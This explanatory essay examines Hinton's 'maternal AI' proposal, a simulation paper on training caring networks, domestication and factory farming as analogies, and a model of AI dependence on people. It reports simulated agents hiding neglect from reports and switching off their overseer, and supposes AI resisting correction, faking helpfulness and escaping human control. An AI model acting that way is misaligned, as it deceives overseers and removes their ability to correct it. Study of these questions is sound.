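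A baby can influence a mother who already wants it to thrive. She evolved that desire because her baby carries copies of her genes, and an AI has no such genetic stake in people. Hinton answers that developers can instill a similar desire in an AI. That seems reasonable but incomplete. Adoptive parents show that care can work without the genetic benefit that explains why it evolved, so an AI would not need a reproductive reason to care about people. But it would need a training process that reliably produced such care, which evolved in mothers over millions of years through the deaths of countless infants.

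Care that depends on triggers can also be exploited. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown their own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. The chick influences the behaviour of birds more capable than itself, so Hinton's example is not quite unique, but this case is not an encouraging one. If an AI responded to signs of human distress, a person or another AI could exploit it by faking those signs.

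Hinton no longer seems to expect people to have much control under his proposal. In the *Atlantic* interview he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it. But if it were much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. The AI would be people's guardian, and their safety would depend on how much it cared and how well it understood what was good for them.

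### Whom would the AI treat as its baby?

Parental care is selective, and a mother's devotion to her own young can endanger other mothers' young, as infanticide by female mammals shows. A superintelligence with strong maternal feelings towards its own copies or successors could be worse for people than one with no such feelings, because people would be using electricity and land that its "young" could use.

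AI systems have no genes, so Hamilton's rule does not apply to them directly. But a copy of an AI resembles the original more closely than any child resembles its parent. If AI systems ever multiplied by copying themselves and competed for resources, selection would favour those that helped their copies, and any maternal feelings towards people would have to survive that pressure.

The best reply is that parents come to care for whatever they meet in the right circumstances, as herring gulls do when they accept strange chicks. Developers control what an AI meets in training and could make sure it always meets people. But an AI may still learn too narrow a lesson. In Balogh's simulation, a network that had learned to help two people failed to help a newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases. When Balogh made the network process every person in the same way, it immediately helped people in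 groups of eight and twelve as well, but the designer had to decide in advance who counted as a person.

### Would a caring AI keep its care?

Hinton asks us to imagine offering a mother the chance to turn off her maternal instincts, so that her baby's crying would no longer bother her. Most mothers would refuse, he told TMTPost, because they would realise it would be very bad for the baby. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general point in 2008 that an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now, so the change usually looks like a mistake.

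This is the strongest part of Hinton's case, but the same reasoning applies to bad goals as well as good ones. An AI that cared a great deal about keeping people safe but too little about their freedom would resist correction for the same reason that a mother would refuse to stop loving her child. Developers would therefore need to get the care right before the AI became powerful enough to resist them.

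Care can also fade without anyone choosing to give it up, as it can in hungry mice and in human mothers who lack food or help. An AI that kept learning after its release might change similarly, one small update at a time.

Hinton said at Ai4 that *most* of the AI mothers would want to keep their maternal instinct. When TMTPost raised the danger of rogue systems, he said it would take other AI mothers to restrain one that stopped caring. Suppose each of 100 systems had a 1% chance of losing its maternal instinct. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but there would nearly always be more than 90 others to contain it. If all 100 were copies of one model, a flaw in the model would probably affect them all. The chance of any failure might then be only 1%, but if it happened, there would be no AI mothers left to help. His remedy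 therefore needs AI systems that differ in how they might fail.

Hinton has recently sounded less sure of this. At Starmus, he questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which draws on a report by the Spanish news agency EFE.

### Would it keep adults dependent?

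Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and the head of the AI company World Labs, told CNN at Ai4 that Hinton, a longtime friend, had framed the problem wrongly. She called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity or choose to give it up. Her objection would stand even if maternal AI worked as Hinton hopes, because few adults want to live as babies, even safely in the care of a good mother.

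The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for a related danger, that people will gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose something more important than knowledge, the ability to care about anything. Rousse describes caring as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing without knowing how things will turn out, and keeping promises to one another. An AI that drafted every difficult letter and always recommended the best option would take away the occasions to practise them.

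The obvious reply is that good parents don't enfeeble their children. Rousse cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a good caregiver supports the child's growing ability to act for itself instead of aiming at a fixed result. Rousse also discusses the writer Brian Christian, who sees enfeeblement as a failure of caregiving, in which the AI ends up "spoiling us". On this view, people should want an AI that acts more like a good mother and sometimes refuses to do things they should do themselves.

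Human parents, though, have reasons to let their children become independent that a superintelligence would lack. Children catch up with their parents in ability, parents grow old, and younger siblings compete for food and attention. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, and looking after them might take almost none of its resources. Its only reason to let people run their own lives would be that it valued human independence for its own sake, so developers would have to instil that value as well as a parental instinct.

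They would also have to decide how much weight to give it. Christian points out that carers often act against what somebody wants at the moment, for that person's own good. That is reasonable when a toddler wants to play with a knife, but stopping an adult from climbing a dangerous mountain is the loss of agency that Li objects to. Hinton would presumably answer that dependence is better than extinction. Most people would agree if those were the only two possibilities, but Li does not accept that they are.

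### Can a machine care?

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal AI is implausible because AI lacks the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care requires. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* summarises his argument and a response to it, which is that his conclusion is right but biochemistry may not be the whole problem. On this view, simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas a mother cares for her child without continually working out whether the child is still worth the trouble.

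Thagard may be right that an AI could not feel what a mother feels, but people's safety would depend on what a superintelligence did, and protective behaviour may not need any particular chemistry. Female rats, for example, can come to look after pups without the hormones of pregnancy. This doesn't refute Thagard, because their brains still contain many other chemicals, but it shows that the same behaviour can arise in more than one way.

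The point about strategy is harder to answer. An AI that treated people well because this served some other purpose would stop when that purpose changed, and until then it might look no different from one that cared, so there is reason to doubt that good behaviour proves care. But a machine's concern for people need not be strategic, since designers can give an AI a goal to pursue for its own sake.

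Other critics dislike the word "maternal". Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all, and Boran complains of a dated view of motherhood. Fathers and adoptive parents can be just as devoted as mothers, and people partly learn to care for a child by doing it. Hinton could speak of parental care instead without changing his argument much. But if even a mother's commitment depends on experience and support, as research on humans suggests, developers could not expect to install an instinct once and rely on it forever. They would need to find out which conditions sustain care in an AI and maintain them.

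Boran wants governance and accountability instead of maternal instincts. Hinton counts "you can't fire your mother" in favor of a maternal AI, but people could not hold an AI to account if they could not dismiss it. Rules for AI companies would help with the systems that exist now, but would not by themselves restrain a superintelligence that had escaped human control, which is the case Hinton has in mind.

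### Attempts to build a caring drive

The idea of building parental care into AI is older than Hinton's speech. *Recreating the caring drive*, a pseudonymous 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, suggested looking for the combination of training data, network design and scoring rule that would lead gradient descent to produce agents that care about other agents with different goals. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The idea is attractive because researchers would not have to define care. They could train agents in many small artificial worlds and see which conditions produced it.

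Researchers would find it hard to know when they had succeeded. Gradient descent rewards behaviour in the training environment, where an agent that protects others only because it has always been rewarded for doing so will look the same as one that cares what happens to them. The post proposed research and reported no experiments. Byrnes has taken another approach, which is to work out how the human brain produces social instincts and then build something similar. Neuroscientists have found cells that switch pup care on and off in mice, but even in mice they are far from a full description of the mechanism.

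Gopnik made a related suggestion in a 2023 column for the Association for Psychological Science. She wrote that people worried about alignment should look at the parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers who raise human children. In her comparison, people are the parents and the AI is the child. Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Budapest, starts from the similar idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother.

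### Balogh's thirsty people

Balogh's November 2026 paper describes a simulated world in which one neural network, the "mother", raises another, the "child". A few people also live in this world, and at each step there is a 50% chance that one of them asks for water. If the child brings it within two steps, it earns a token of thanks worth 3 points. The child also earns points from a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game that a real child would rather go on playing. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child can use a step to replace it.

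A child that learns only from its own points does not come to care. Balogh proves that if harm to other people affects neither the points nor anything else the network learns from, the network learns the same thing when the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped. In one test, such a child missed about one request every three steps. It could detect that people were thirsty, but nothing in its training made their thirst matter. Balogh notes that richer training might still produce care, so the proof does not settle what happens in large language models.

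The care therefore has to come from outside. Balogh fixes a short list of grades for what happens to the person: 1 if no harm results, 0.2 if the request goes unanswered and 0 for poisoning. The child then learns a measure of how acceptable each action is. The measure takes account of the future as well as the immediate result. If *C* is the smallest amount of harm that the child can still guarantee not to exceed after taking an action, then the action's acceptability is

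*g* = 1 − *C*.

Suppose somebody is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child spends one step on its own task, nothing bad happens immediately, but it then has time either to replace the water or to hand it over, but not both. The best it can do is leave the person thirsty, a harm of 0.8, so the acceptability of carrying on with its task is only 0.2.

| Action | Immediate grade | Acceptability (*g*) |
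|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do its own task in a faster way that uses up the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

The child may take only actions with an acceptability of at least 0.5, so it has to replace the water. If no action reaches 0.5, it must take one of those that score highest. It chooses whichever of the allowed actions it likes best.

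This rule is a veto, and Balogh compares it with gentler methods. One subtracts a penalty for harm. If the penalty is 1,000 points and helping is worth 3, the child does harm whenever its own task is worth more than 1,003. Another multiplies the value of a harmful action by a small number. In Balogh's example, helping is worth about 34 points once future rewards are included. When harmful actions count for half their value, a one-off bonus of more than 36 points makes harm the better choice. The bonus needed rises to about 3,400 points when they count for a hundredth of their value, and to about 34 million when they count for a millionth. With any multiplier, a large enough reward still makes harm the better choice. The veto prevents this by removing the harmful action from the options.

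Balogh also proves that a penalty can replace the veto if the child's values can never exceed a known limit and the penalty is more than twice that limit. But it is hard to see how anybody could know the limit for a superintelligence.

During the upbringing, the mother network checks each action the child proposes. If the action would be harmful, the mother blocks it, the child earns nothing for that attempt, and the right action goes ahead instead. The child's measure also learns to reproduce the mother's judgements, so that the child can use them after the mother is removed. To test this, Balogh removed the mother and then raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. The child never chose its own task where it could have prevented harm, and the remaining harm was the minimum possible in that world.

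In one of the most useful experiments, Balogh gave the child a new action, "hide", which let it neglect somebody while the official report showed nothing wrong. A child whose measure had learned from reports used it at nearly every step and did 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, none of which appeared in the reports. A child whose measure tracked the person's actual state classed hiding as harmful the first time it saw the result. The first child's failure is a small version of the problem with LeCun's drive to perceive joy. A caring system needs to care about people themselves, not signs that they are doing well.

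Balogh also asked whether care would last as the child learned other things, since new learning can overwrite old. The child accepts a change to its network only if it can still make every required judgement by a safe margin. Balogh tested this rule in a second simulated world, where the child speaks to people, using training that deliberately made a harmful word and a harmless one look alike to the network. In one run the rule rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes outright, so protecting care can slow other learning considerably.

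After this training, Balogh tested three trained networks from 162 starting situations each, for a total of 486 episodes. In the 270 speech-world episodes, the networks always delivered a response and never output the harmful word. In the 216 water episodes, they caused no avoidable harm, although 54 began too late for anyone to help. Without the veto, all 90 speech situations ended in harm. The caring networks earned about a third as many points for themselves as a network without the veto.

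These results are less impressive than they look. An episode lasts at most two actions. The tests covered every starting situation with an open request for groups of two to four people, so they are close to a complete check of that world, but they are little evidence about any other. When Balogh let two people be thirsty at once, or limited the water supply, the old measure permitted harmful actions. An earlier version of the child also failed a test whose pass marks Balogh had fixed in advance. Two of the marks turned out to be unsuitable, but in one run of five the child did cause a good deal of avoidable harm, because its measure counted only immediate consequences.

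The simulation leaves out most of what makes Hinton's problem hard. People wrote the list of harms and gave the child a correct model of its world. They also sorted every situation into 27 types, whereas a real AI would have to recognise need and harm in ordinary life. The child's rewards grew, but Balogh did not measure whether it became more capable than its mother, and a superintelligence is dangerous because it is more capable than the people who trained it.

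The child's care did not extend to its mother either. When Balogh gave it a switch that turned her off, the child did better by using it if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. In simulations where the thanks were worth half as much as the task, all five children she raised by stopping their mistakes frequently turned her off.

Another problem is that larger models can inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Balogh discusses experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2026) in which one language model picked up another's traits by training on number sequences that had no visible connection to those traits. This happened when the two models shared a starting point or were otherwise closely matched. A caring AI might pass on its care this way, but an AI could also pass on flaws without anyone noticing.

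Balogh also has no general result on whether the child would keep its care if it were able to remove that care. The proofs assume that the child cannot tamper with the veto or with the rule that protects it during learning. This assumption makes the design closer to LeCun's hard-wired guardrails than to Hinton's mother, who could switch off her instincts but doesn't want to.

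## What did domestication do to the animals humans took in?

In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a local newspaper, Samuel Butler expected machines to keep people as comfortably as people keep horses and dogs. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote that people treat their animals "on the whole, with great kindness". He thought machines would treat people the same way because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, just as people depend on livestock.

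The letter is partly a joke. Butler claims that meat-eating has made animals happier on balance, and he ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. But he also saw that machines might stop needing people if they ever became able to reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. His forecast rests on the claims that people have treated domestic animals well and that an animal is safe as long as people need it. We can test both claims against the history of these animals.

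### How domestication works

Most wild animals run from people or attack them, and many will not breed in captivity. Domestication starts when some individuals tolerate people better than others and leave more young as a result. At first this may happen without anyone planning it, as when the boldest wolves eat the scraps around a camp. Later, people decide which animals mate. A farmer who slaughters the bull that charges him and breeds from the calm one makes the next generation a little calmer. He can select for milk or strength in the same way. After enough generations, the animals may be unable to live without people.

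Biologists disagree about which of these changes makes an animal domestic. In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) treats the essential feature as one species controlling another's reproductive success to get resources or services from it. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) count a population as domestic only if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Under that definition, dogs can be domestic but horses and pigs are not (Brookshire 2025, *National Geographic*), presumably because horses and pigs do well when they escape. Bedbugs also qualify, even though people never chose to keep them.

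Selection for tameness probably came early, since people can't milk or ride an animal that panics. Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, studied it in the wild ancestor of the chicken. They scored each bird's fear as a person approached, then bred one line from the calmest birds and another from the most fearful. After eight generations they crossed the two lines and looked for stretches of DNA that went with tameness. These overlapped with stretches that affect the sizes of different parts of the brain, including some stretches already found in a cross between wild and domestic chickens. Breeding for calmness therefore seems to have acted on some of the same parts of the genome as domestication, although the cross started from only eight birds.

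### The Russian farm foxes

The best-known attempt to repeat domestication began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to turn foxes into something like dogs. He suspected that the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats of many domestic animals were by-products of selection for tameness. *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017) describes how his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested hundreds of foxes each year. Wearing thick gloves, she opened each cage and put a stick inside. Most of the early foxes attacked or cowered at the back. She bred from the few that stayed calm and avoided mating close relatives.

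The first calm foxes only tolerated people. In the fourth and fifth generations, pups that could barely walk wagged their tails when Trut approached, and in the sixth, some whined for attention and licked people as dogs do. Trut called these foxes the elite, and they grew from 2% of the sixth generation to about 70% of the foxes by 2017, after 58 generations.

To test whether pups learned tameness from their mothers, Trut moved embryos between tame females and females from a line the team had bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. When one aggressive vixen's friendly foster pups ran to greet people, she growled at them, grabbed them by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

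Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, accept that Belyaev's foxes became tamer but dispute what else the experiment proves. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, not from the wild. They descended from foxes that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter there holding a fox in his arms. Belyaev probably concentrated a friendliness that some of the foxes already had, which would explain why he needed so few generations.

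The evidence for the other dog-like traits is weaker. Canadian farm foxes already had white patches and, occasionally, floppy ears before the Russian experiment. In that experiment, 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones still had floppy ears after three weeks. The difference was larger for white patches, at 12% against 1%, but nobody has shown that the tamest selected foxes were the ones that had them, and a trait can become common by chance in a small population. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), argues that these standards are too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of traits, but agrees that there is little evidence that the same genes produce both tameness and the other traits.

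Belyaev also tried to breed river otters, starting with wild ones unaccustomed to people. Few of them bred in captivity, and the project ended.

### Was it a good bargain?

In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), the journalist Stephen Budiansky argued that domestication was a good bargain for the animals, since the species that joined people flourished while many of their wild relatives declined. Population figures support his argument. The world has roughly 700 million to a billion dogs, but perhaps 250,000 wolves. It has about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last of their wild ancestors, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627.

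But a cow gains nothing from her species being numerous. People keep so many cows because they want beef and milk, and the way they produce them often makes a cow's life short or unpleasant. Breeding has also created needs that only people can meet. Wild sheep shed their wool every year, but a merino's wool keeps growing until somebody shears it. In 2015 rescuers near Canberra found a stray merino that could hardly walk and sheared about 40 kilograms of wool off him. Shearing him was kind, but he needed it only because people had bred sheep whose wool keeps growing.

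### Dogs and cats

Pets are the best evidence for Butler's optimism, because most owners keep them for company rather than for meat or labour. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 97% of American pet owners said their pets were part of the family, and about half said their pets were as much a part of it as a human member. A well-kept dog has regular meals, a warm place to sleep and medical care that wild wolves do not get.

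Pets also have some influence over their owners. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), Karen McComb and colleagues recorded ten cats purring, both when they wanted food and when they did not. The food-seeking purrs contained a higher-pitched sound, at about the frequency of a human baby's cry. Listeners found these purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat, and found them less urgent once the researchers removed the high-pitched sound. Cats may therefore get fed partly by triggering a response that people evolved for infants, much as puppies benefit from the baby schema. This influence is limited, since a cat has no say in whether its owner neuters it or gives it up.

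Affection has not stopped people from breeding pets with painful defects. People breed bulldogs with flat faces because buyers like the look, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. The puppies' heads are also so large that vets have to deliver most litters by caesarean. Evans and Adams (2010) found a rate of 86% in a British survey.

Dalmatians have a less visible problem, a mutation that raises the uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones. All purebred Dalmatians used to carry it. In 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer to bring back the normal gene, then bred the descendants with Dalmatians until they looked like other Dalmatians. The American Kennel Club did not permanently accept these dogs until 2011, after decades of objections from breeders who wanted to keep the breed pure. Those breeders were presumably devoted to their dogs, but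 their firm ideas about what a Dalmatian should be left more dogs at risk of bladder stones.

A general fondness for pets also does little for an animal that nobody wants. By most estimates, American shelters killed more than 10 million dogs and cats a year in the early 1970s. In 2024 they killed about 600,000, according to Shelter Animals Count, which collects shelter records. Much of the decline came from people neutering animals so that fewer were born.

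### Working horses after the engine

Horses show what can happen when people stop needing an animal's work. The United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors, lorries and cars then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. He remarks that all these horses could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

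Many owners sold their horses for slaughter, and in the 1920s a firm in Illinois began canning horsemeat as dog food. But lower breeding alone could have caused the American decline, which averaged 4.8% a year. If every horse lived to the age of 20, a stable population would need 5 foals a year for every 100 horses. With only 3, the population would have shrunk at roughly the rate it did. This doesn't tell us how many horses owners killed, but it shows that a population can nearly disappear without anyone killing the animals.

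Horses survived the loss of most of their work because some people still liked them. The American Horse Council counted about 6.7 million in the United States in 2023, most of them kept for riding, racing and shows. Many probably live better than the horses that hauled coal, but there are far fewer horses now than when people relied on them for work.

Horses are an imperfect comparison for people because owners decided how many foals to breed, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children, and they can own land and grow food. If AI made human labour worthless, people would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, but their numbers would not fall just because nobody wanted to employ them. They would be in the horse's position only if they also lost control of the resources they live on.

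### Is training an AI like breeding an animal?

Butler compared people to dogs, but other writers compare AI to the dog and people to its breeders, because developers shape AI systems by repeatedly favouring the behaviour they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

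Yudkowsky argues from natural selection, as he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so an AI trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better model, because breeders can see what they are getting and change course. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably have these traits across the present range of human ability. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might fail only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

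The fox experiment gives some support to his view. Trut selected the foxes for how they behaved when she opened a cage, and their friendliness carried over to other settings. In 1974 she moved into a small house with a fox called Pushinka, who waited for her at the window and laid a newborn pup at her feet.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave two replies to Christiano's argument in 2025. First, selection shapes only what the selector can detect. Tigers can be bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, and an AI could likewise pass every test while having an equally glaring feature that the tests miss. Second, a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal and can change it only so much, while a neural network could become a much wider range of things. Even with that advantage, breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also left them unable to breathe properly.

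Pushinka also illustrates the first reply. One evening she ran at a night guard, barking like a watchdog, though she had never been aggressive towards a person before. She stopped when she heard Trut talking calmly to the man. Trut was delighted by her loyalty, but she had bred foxes for friendliness to people and never for defending one person against another. The otters support the second reply, since the same breeder failed with a different animal.

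One critic of MIRI's position responded that developers have much finer control than breeders, who could never breed a dog to speak English. Developers can show a network billions of examples of what to do, and networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit the examples, not arbitrary ones. On this view, the hard part is choosing examples that lead to the right behaviour in new situations. That describes the problem better than the tiger comparison does, but breeders have always been cleverer than their animals and able to get rid of the dangerous ones, and this might not be true of the developers of a superintelligence.

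### How long would an AI need people?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine Butler's claim that machines would be kind because they depended on people. In their mathematical model, families of AI systems compete, and the families that multiply fastest take over. Each copy either helps people, which uses a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to make more copies, or keeps all its resources for itself. Even if all AI systems need a thriving human population, a family gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people, because rivals that don't help also benefit.

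The advantage comes from disasters. Copies in a family share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all, and people then choose which copies to restore. If people prefer the helpful ones, helping works like insurance. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each AI generation and *f* the share of copies that help. Suppose people restore every helpful copy and no others, and the AI cannot repair itself. The family's growth is then proportional to *f* in a disaster and to 1 − *cf* in normal times. Because growth compounds, selection favours the value of *f* that maximises the average logarithm of growth:

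*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

The best fraction of copies that help is *f* = *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1, where *p* is the chance of disaster and *c* is the loss from helping. With a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% loss from helping, a fifth of the copies help. A family with no helpers grows faster in good times but dies out in the first disaster.

Human mistakes and AI self-repair both lower this share. Let *s* be people's accuracy, so that they restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *a* be the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. The favoured share becomes

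*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if that is negative. With the same 2% and 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Human accuracy (*s*) | AI self-repair (*a*) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the AI's capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of theirs. People would then be like horses after tractors arrived, still able to do useful work but no longer worth feeding. This can happen even if the AI doesn't improve, because if it multiplies while the human capacity for repairs stays the same, each copy can expect less human help and self-repair matters more.

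People can do better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours AI that helps all the time. But telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes effort, and everybody benefits whether or not they make it, so people may stop.

Punishment is less reliable. In one example, Lo and Zhao let people cut the growth of systems they judge to be selfish. If the cut is less than about 12%, selfish systems still grow faster than helpful ones. Above about 56%, systems that fake helpfulness grow faster than helpful ones, because people sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake. The effects of punishment also don't last once it stops. If people then treat all systems alike, disasters are rare and helping reduces a system's growth by 5% per AI generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about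 8% of its earlier value after 50 AI generations, or one human generation in this example.

An AI may also give people some help, but too little for them to survive. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of disasters from the same starting point, with an AI that could repair itself. In 52% of the simulations, people secured enough help within ten generations for their numbers to keep growing. In the model, an AI that could not repair itself could not drive people to extinction, because it would lose its repairers as the number of people fell, and so would shrink too.

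Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The AI systems they describe also do not plan, whereas a superintelligence that understood its dependence on people could try to end that dependence.

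## How does factory farming treat animals, and why does it persist?

Chickens show that being useful to people doesn't keep an animal safe, contrary to what Butler supposed. People slaughter more chickens than all other land animals combined, and they breed replacements for every one. Most of these chickens live for a few weeks in crowded barns, and many grow too fast for their legs and hearts. Factory farming means raising animals indoors at high density for the lowest cost per unit of food. Hardly anybody involved wants the animals to suffer. They suffer mainly because buyers choose on price and preventing the suffering usually costs money.

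### The number of animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 11 for every person alive. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. These figures come from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. People slaughtered 4.2 billion ducks, more than cows, pigs and sheep combined.

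Governments report farmed fish by weight, so researchers estimate their number by dividing the tonnage of each species by the estimated weight of one fish. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. Most of these fish suffocate in air or die in icy slurry without being stunned. Under 1% have legal protection at slaughter designed for their species, according to Compassion in World Farming's *The scale of fish farming exposed* (2023).

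The share of animals on factory farms depends on how a factory farm is defined. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains how the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, reached its figure of 99% for the United States. The institute took the number of animals on farms of each size from the national farm census and applied the government's thresholds for a "concentrated animal feeding operation". A medium-sized operation confines at least 300 cows or 37,500 chickens for at least 45 days a year. The thresholds ignore floor space, so a large, roomy barn would also count, though there are probably few of those. By this measure, 75% of American cows live on factory farms for part of the year, compared with over 98% of pigs and hens.

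An estimated 74% of farmed land animals worldwide live on factory farms, or 94% of all farmed animals if nearly every fish farm counts as one. Anthis and Anthis warn in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* that the land figure relies heavily on older numbers from an institute that did not explain its methods clearly. The land figure also counts only animals alive at any one time. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, live so briefly that one barn can hold several flocks a year, so factory farms probably account for an even larger share of the animals killed.

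### The life of a broiler chicken

A broiler hatches in an incubator, weighs about 45 grams and never meets its mother. Workers take it to a barn with thousands of other chicks, which has plenty of room at first but becomes crowded as the birds grow. EU law allows 33 kilograms of chicken per square metre, or up to 42 if the farm meets extra conditions, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of chickens kept for meat production*. These limits equal about 16 and 21 birds, according to WATTAgNet's *UK sets chicken stocking requirement*. At 16 birds per square metre, each has roughly the area of a sheet of A4 paper, and at 21, about three-quarters of a sheet.

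The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded in *Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023) that crowding begins to harm chickens' feet, walking and natural behaviour above 11 kilograms of bird per square metre. EFSA's experts gave their certainty in this conclusion only as a range, from 66% to 100%. The basic legal limit is three times as high, at 33 kilograms.

Fast-growing broiler chickens gain more than 60 grams a day. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reports that many have trouble walking by the time they are slaughtered. In a Danish survey, 36.2% of conventional broilers had moderate to severe walking problems shortly before slaughter, compared with 9.8% of slow-growing organic ones. The organic birds also had better housing, but in an experiment that kept all the birds in similar conditions, 27–39% of fast-growing birds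 were obviously lame, compared with 10% of a slower-growing breed. Other studies found much lower rates in both fast- and slow-growing birds. Weight alone does not explain the difference, because birds that reached 2.7 kilograms in 54 days walked worse than birds that took 81 days.

A bird that walks badly sits more, often on litter soaked with droppings that can burn its skin. *Effects of season, catching method, and thinning on carcass quality* describes a comparison in which 26.7% of fast-growing birds had hock burns, against 14.6% of slower-growing birds. *Effects of genetic strain, stocking density, and age on broiler behavior* reports that by 39 days, only 1.6% of conventional broilers and 2.4% of a slower-growing breed were walking at any one time.

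About 2% of the broiler chickens on eight Danish farms died between the end of their first week and slaughter. AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues examined 2,508 of the dead birds and found signs of circulatory collapse in 81% (*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, 2026). Slower-growing birds had nearly the same death rate as conventional ones, though they lived a week longer. They were less likely to have enlarged hearts but more likely to have kidney disease. Slower growth seems to help the birds' legs more reliably than it prevents deaths.

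The conventional birds in that study were slaughtered at about 34 days old. American broilers are slaughtered at about 47 days, because US producers want heavier birds. A chicken can live for many years. US federal law requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs but not chickens, although most plants stun chickens anyway.

The parents of broilers live longer than their offspring because they have to reach adulthood to breed. They carry the same genes for rapid growth and would become unhealthily heavy if they ate freely, so farmers restrict their feed. Riber and Wurtz report that this can leave them chronically hungry.

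### How breeders changed the chicken

Most of this growth is genetic. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta (2014) raised three kinds of chicken: one that nobody had selectively bred since 1957, another left unselected since 1978, and a commercial breed from 2005. They gave 180 chicks of each kind the same modern feed. After 56 days, the birds weighed an average of 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams, respectively. The 2005 breed was more than four times as heavy as the 1957 line, and better feed cannot explain the difference.

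The modern birds also needed far less feed to produce meat. The 1957 birds used 28.2 grams of feed for every gram of breast meat they gained, and the 2005 birds used 9.4 grams. Some of the difference was due to the 1957 birds spilling more of their feed.

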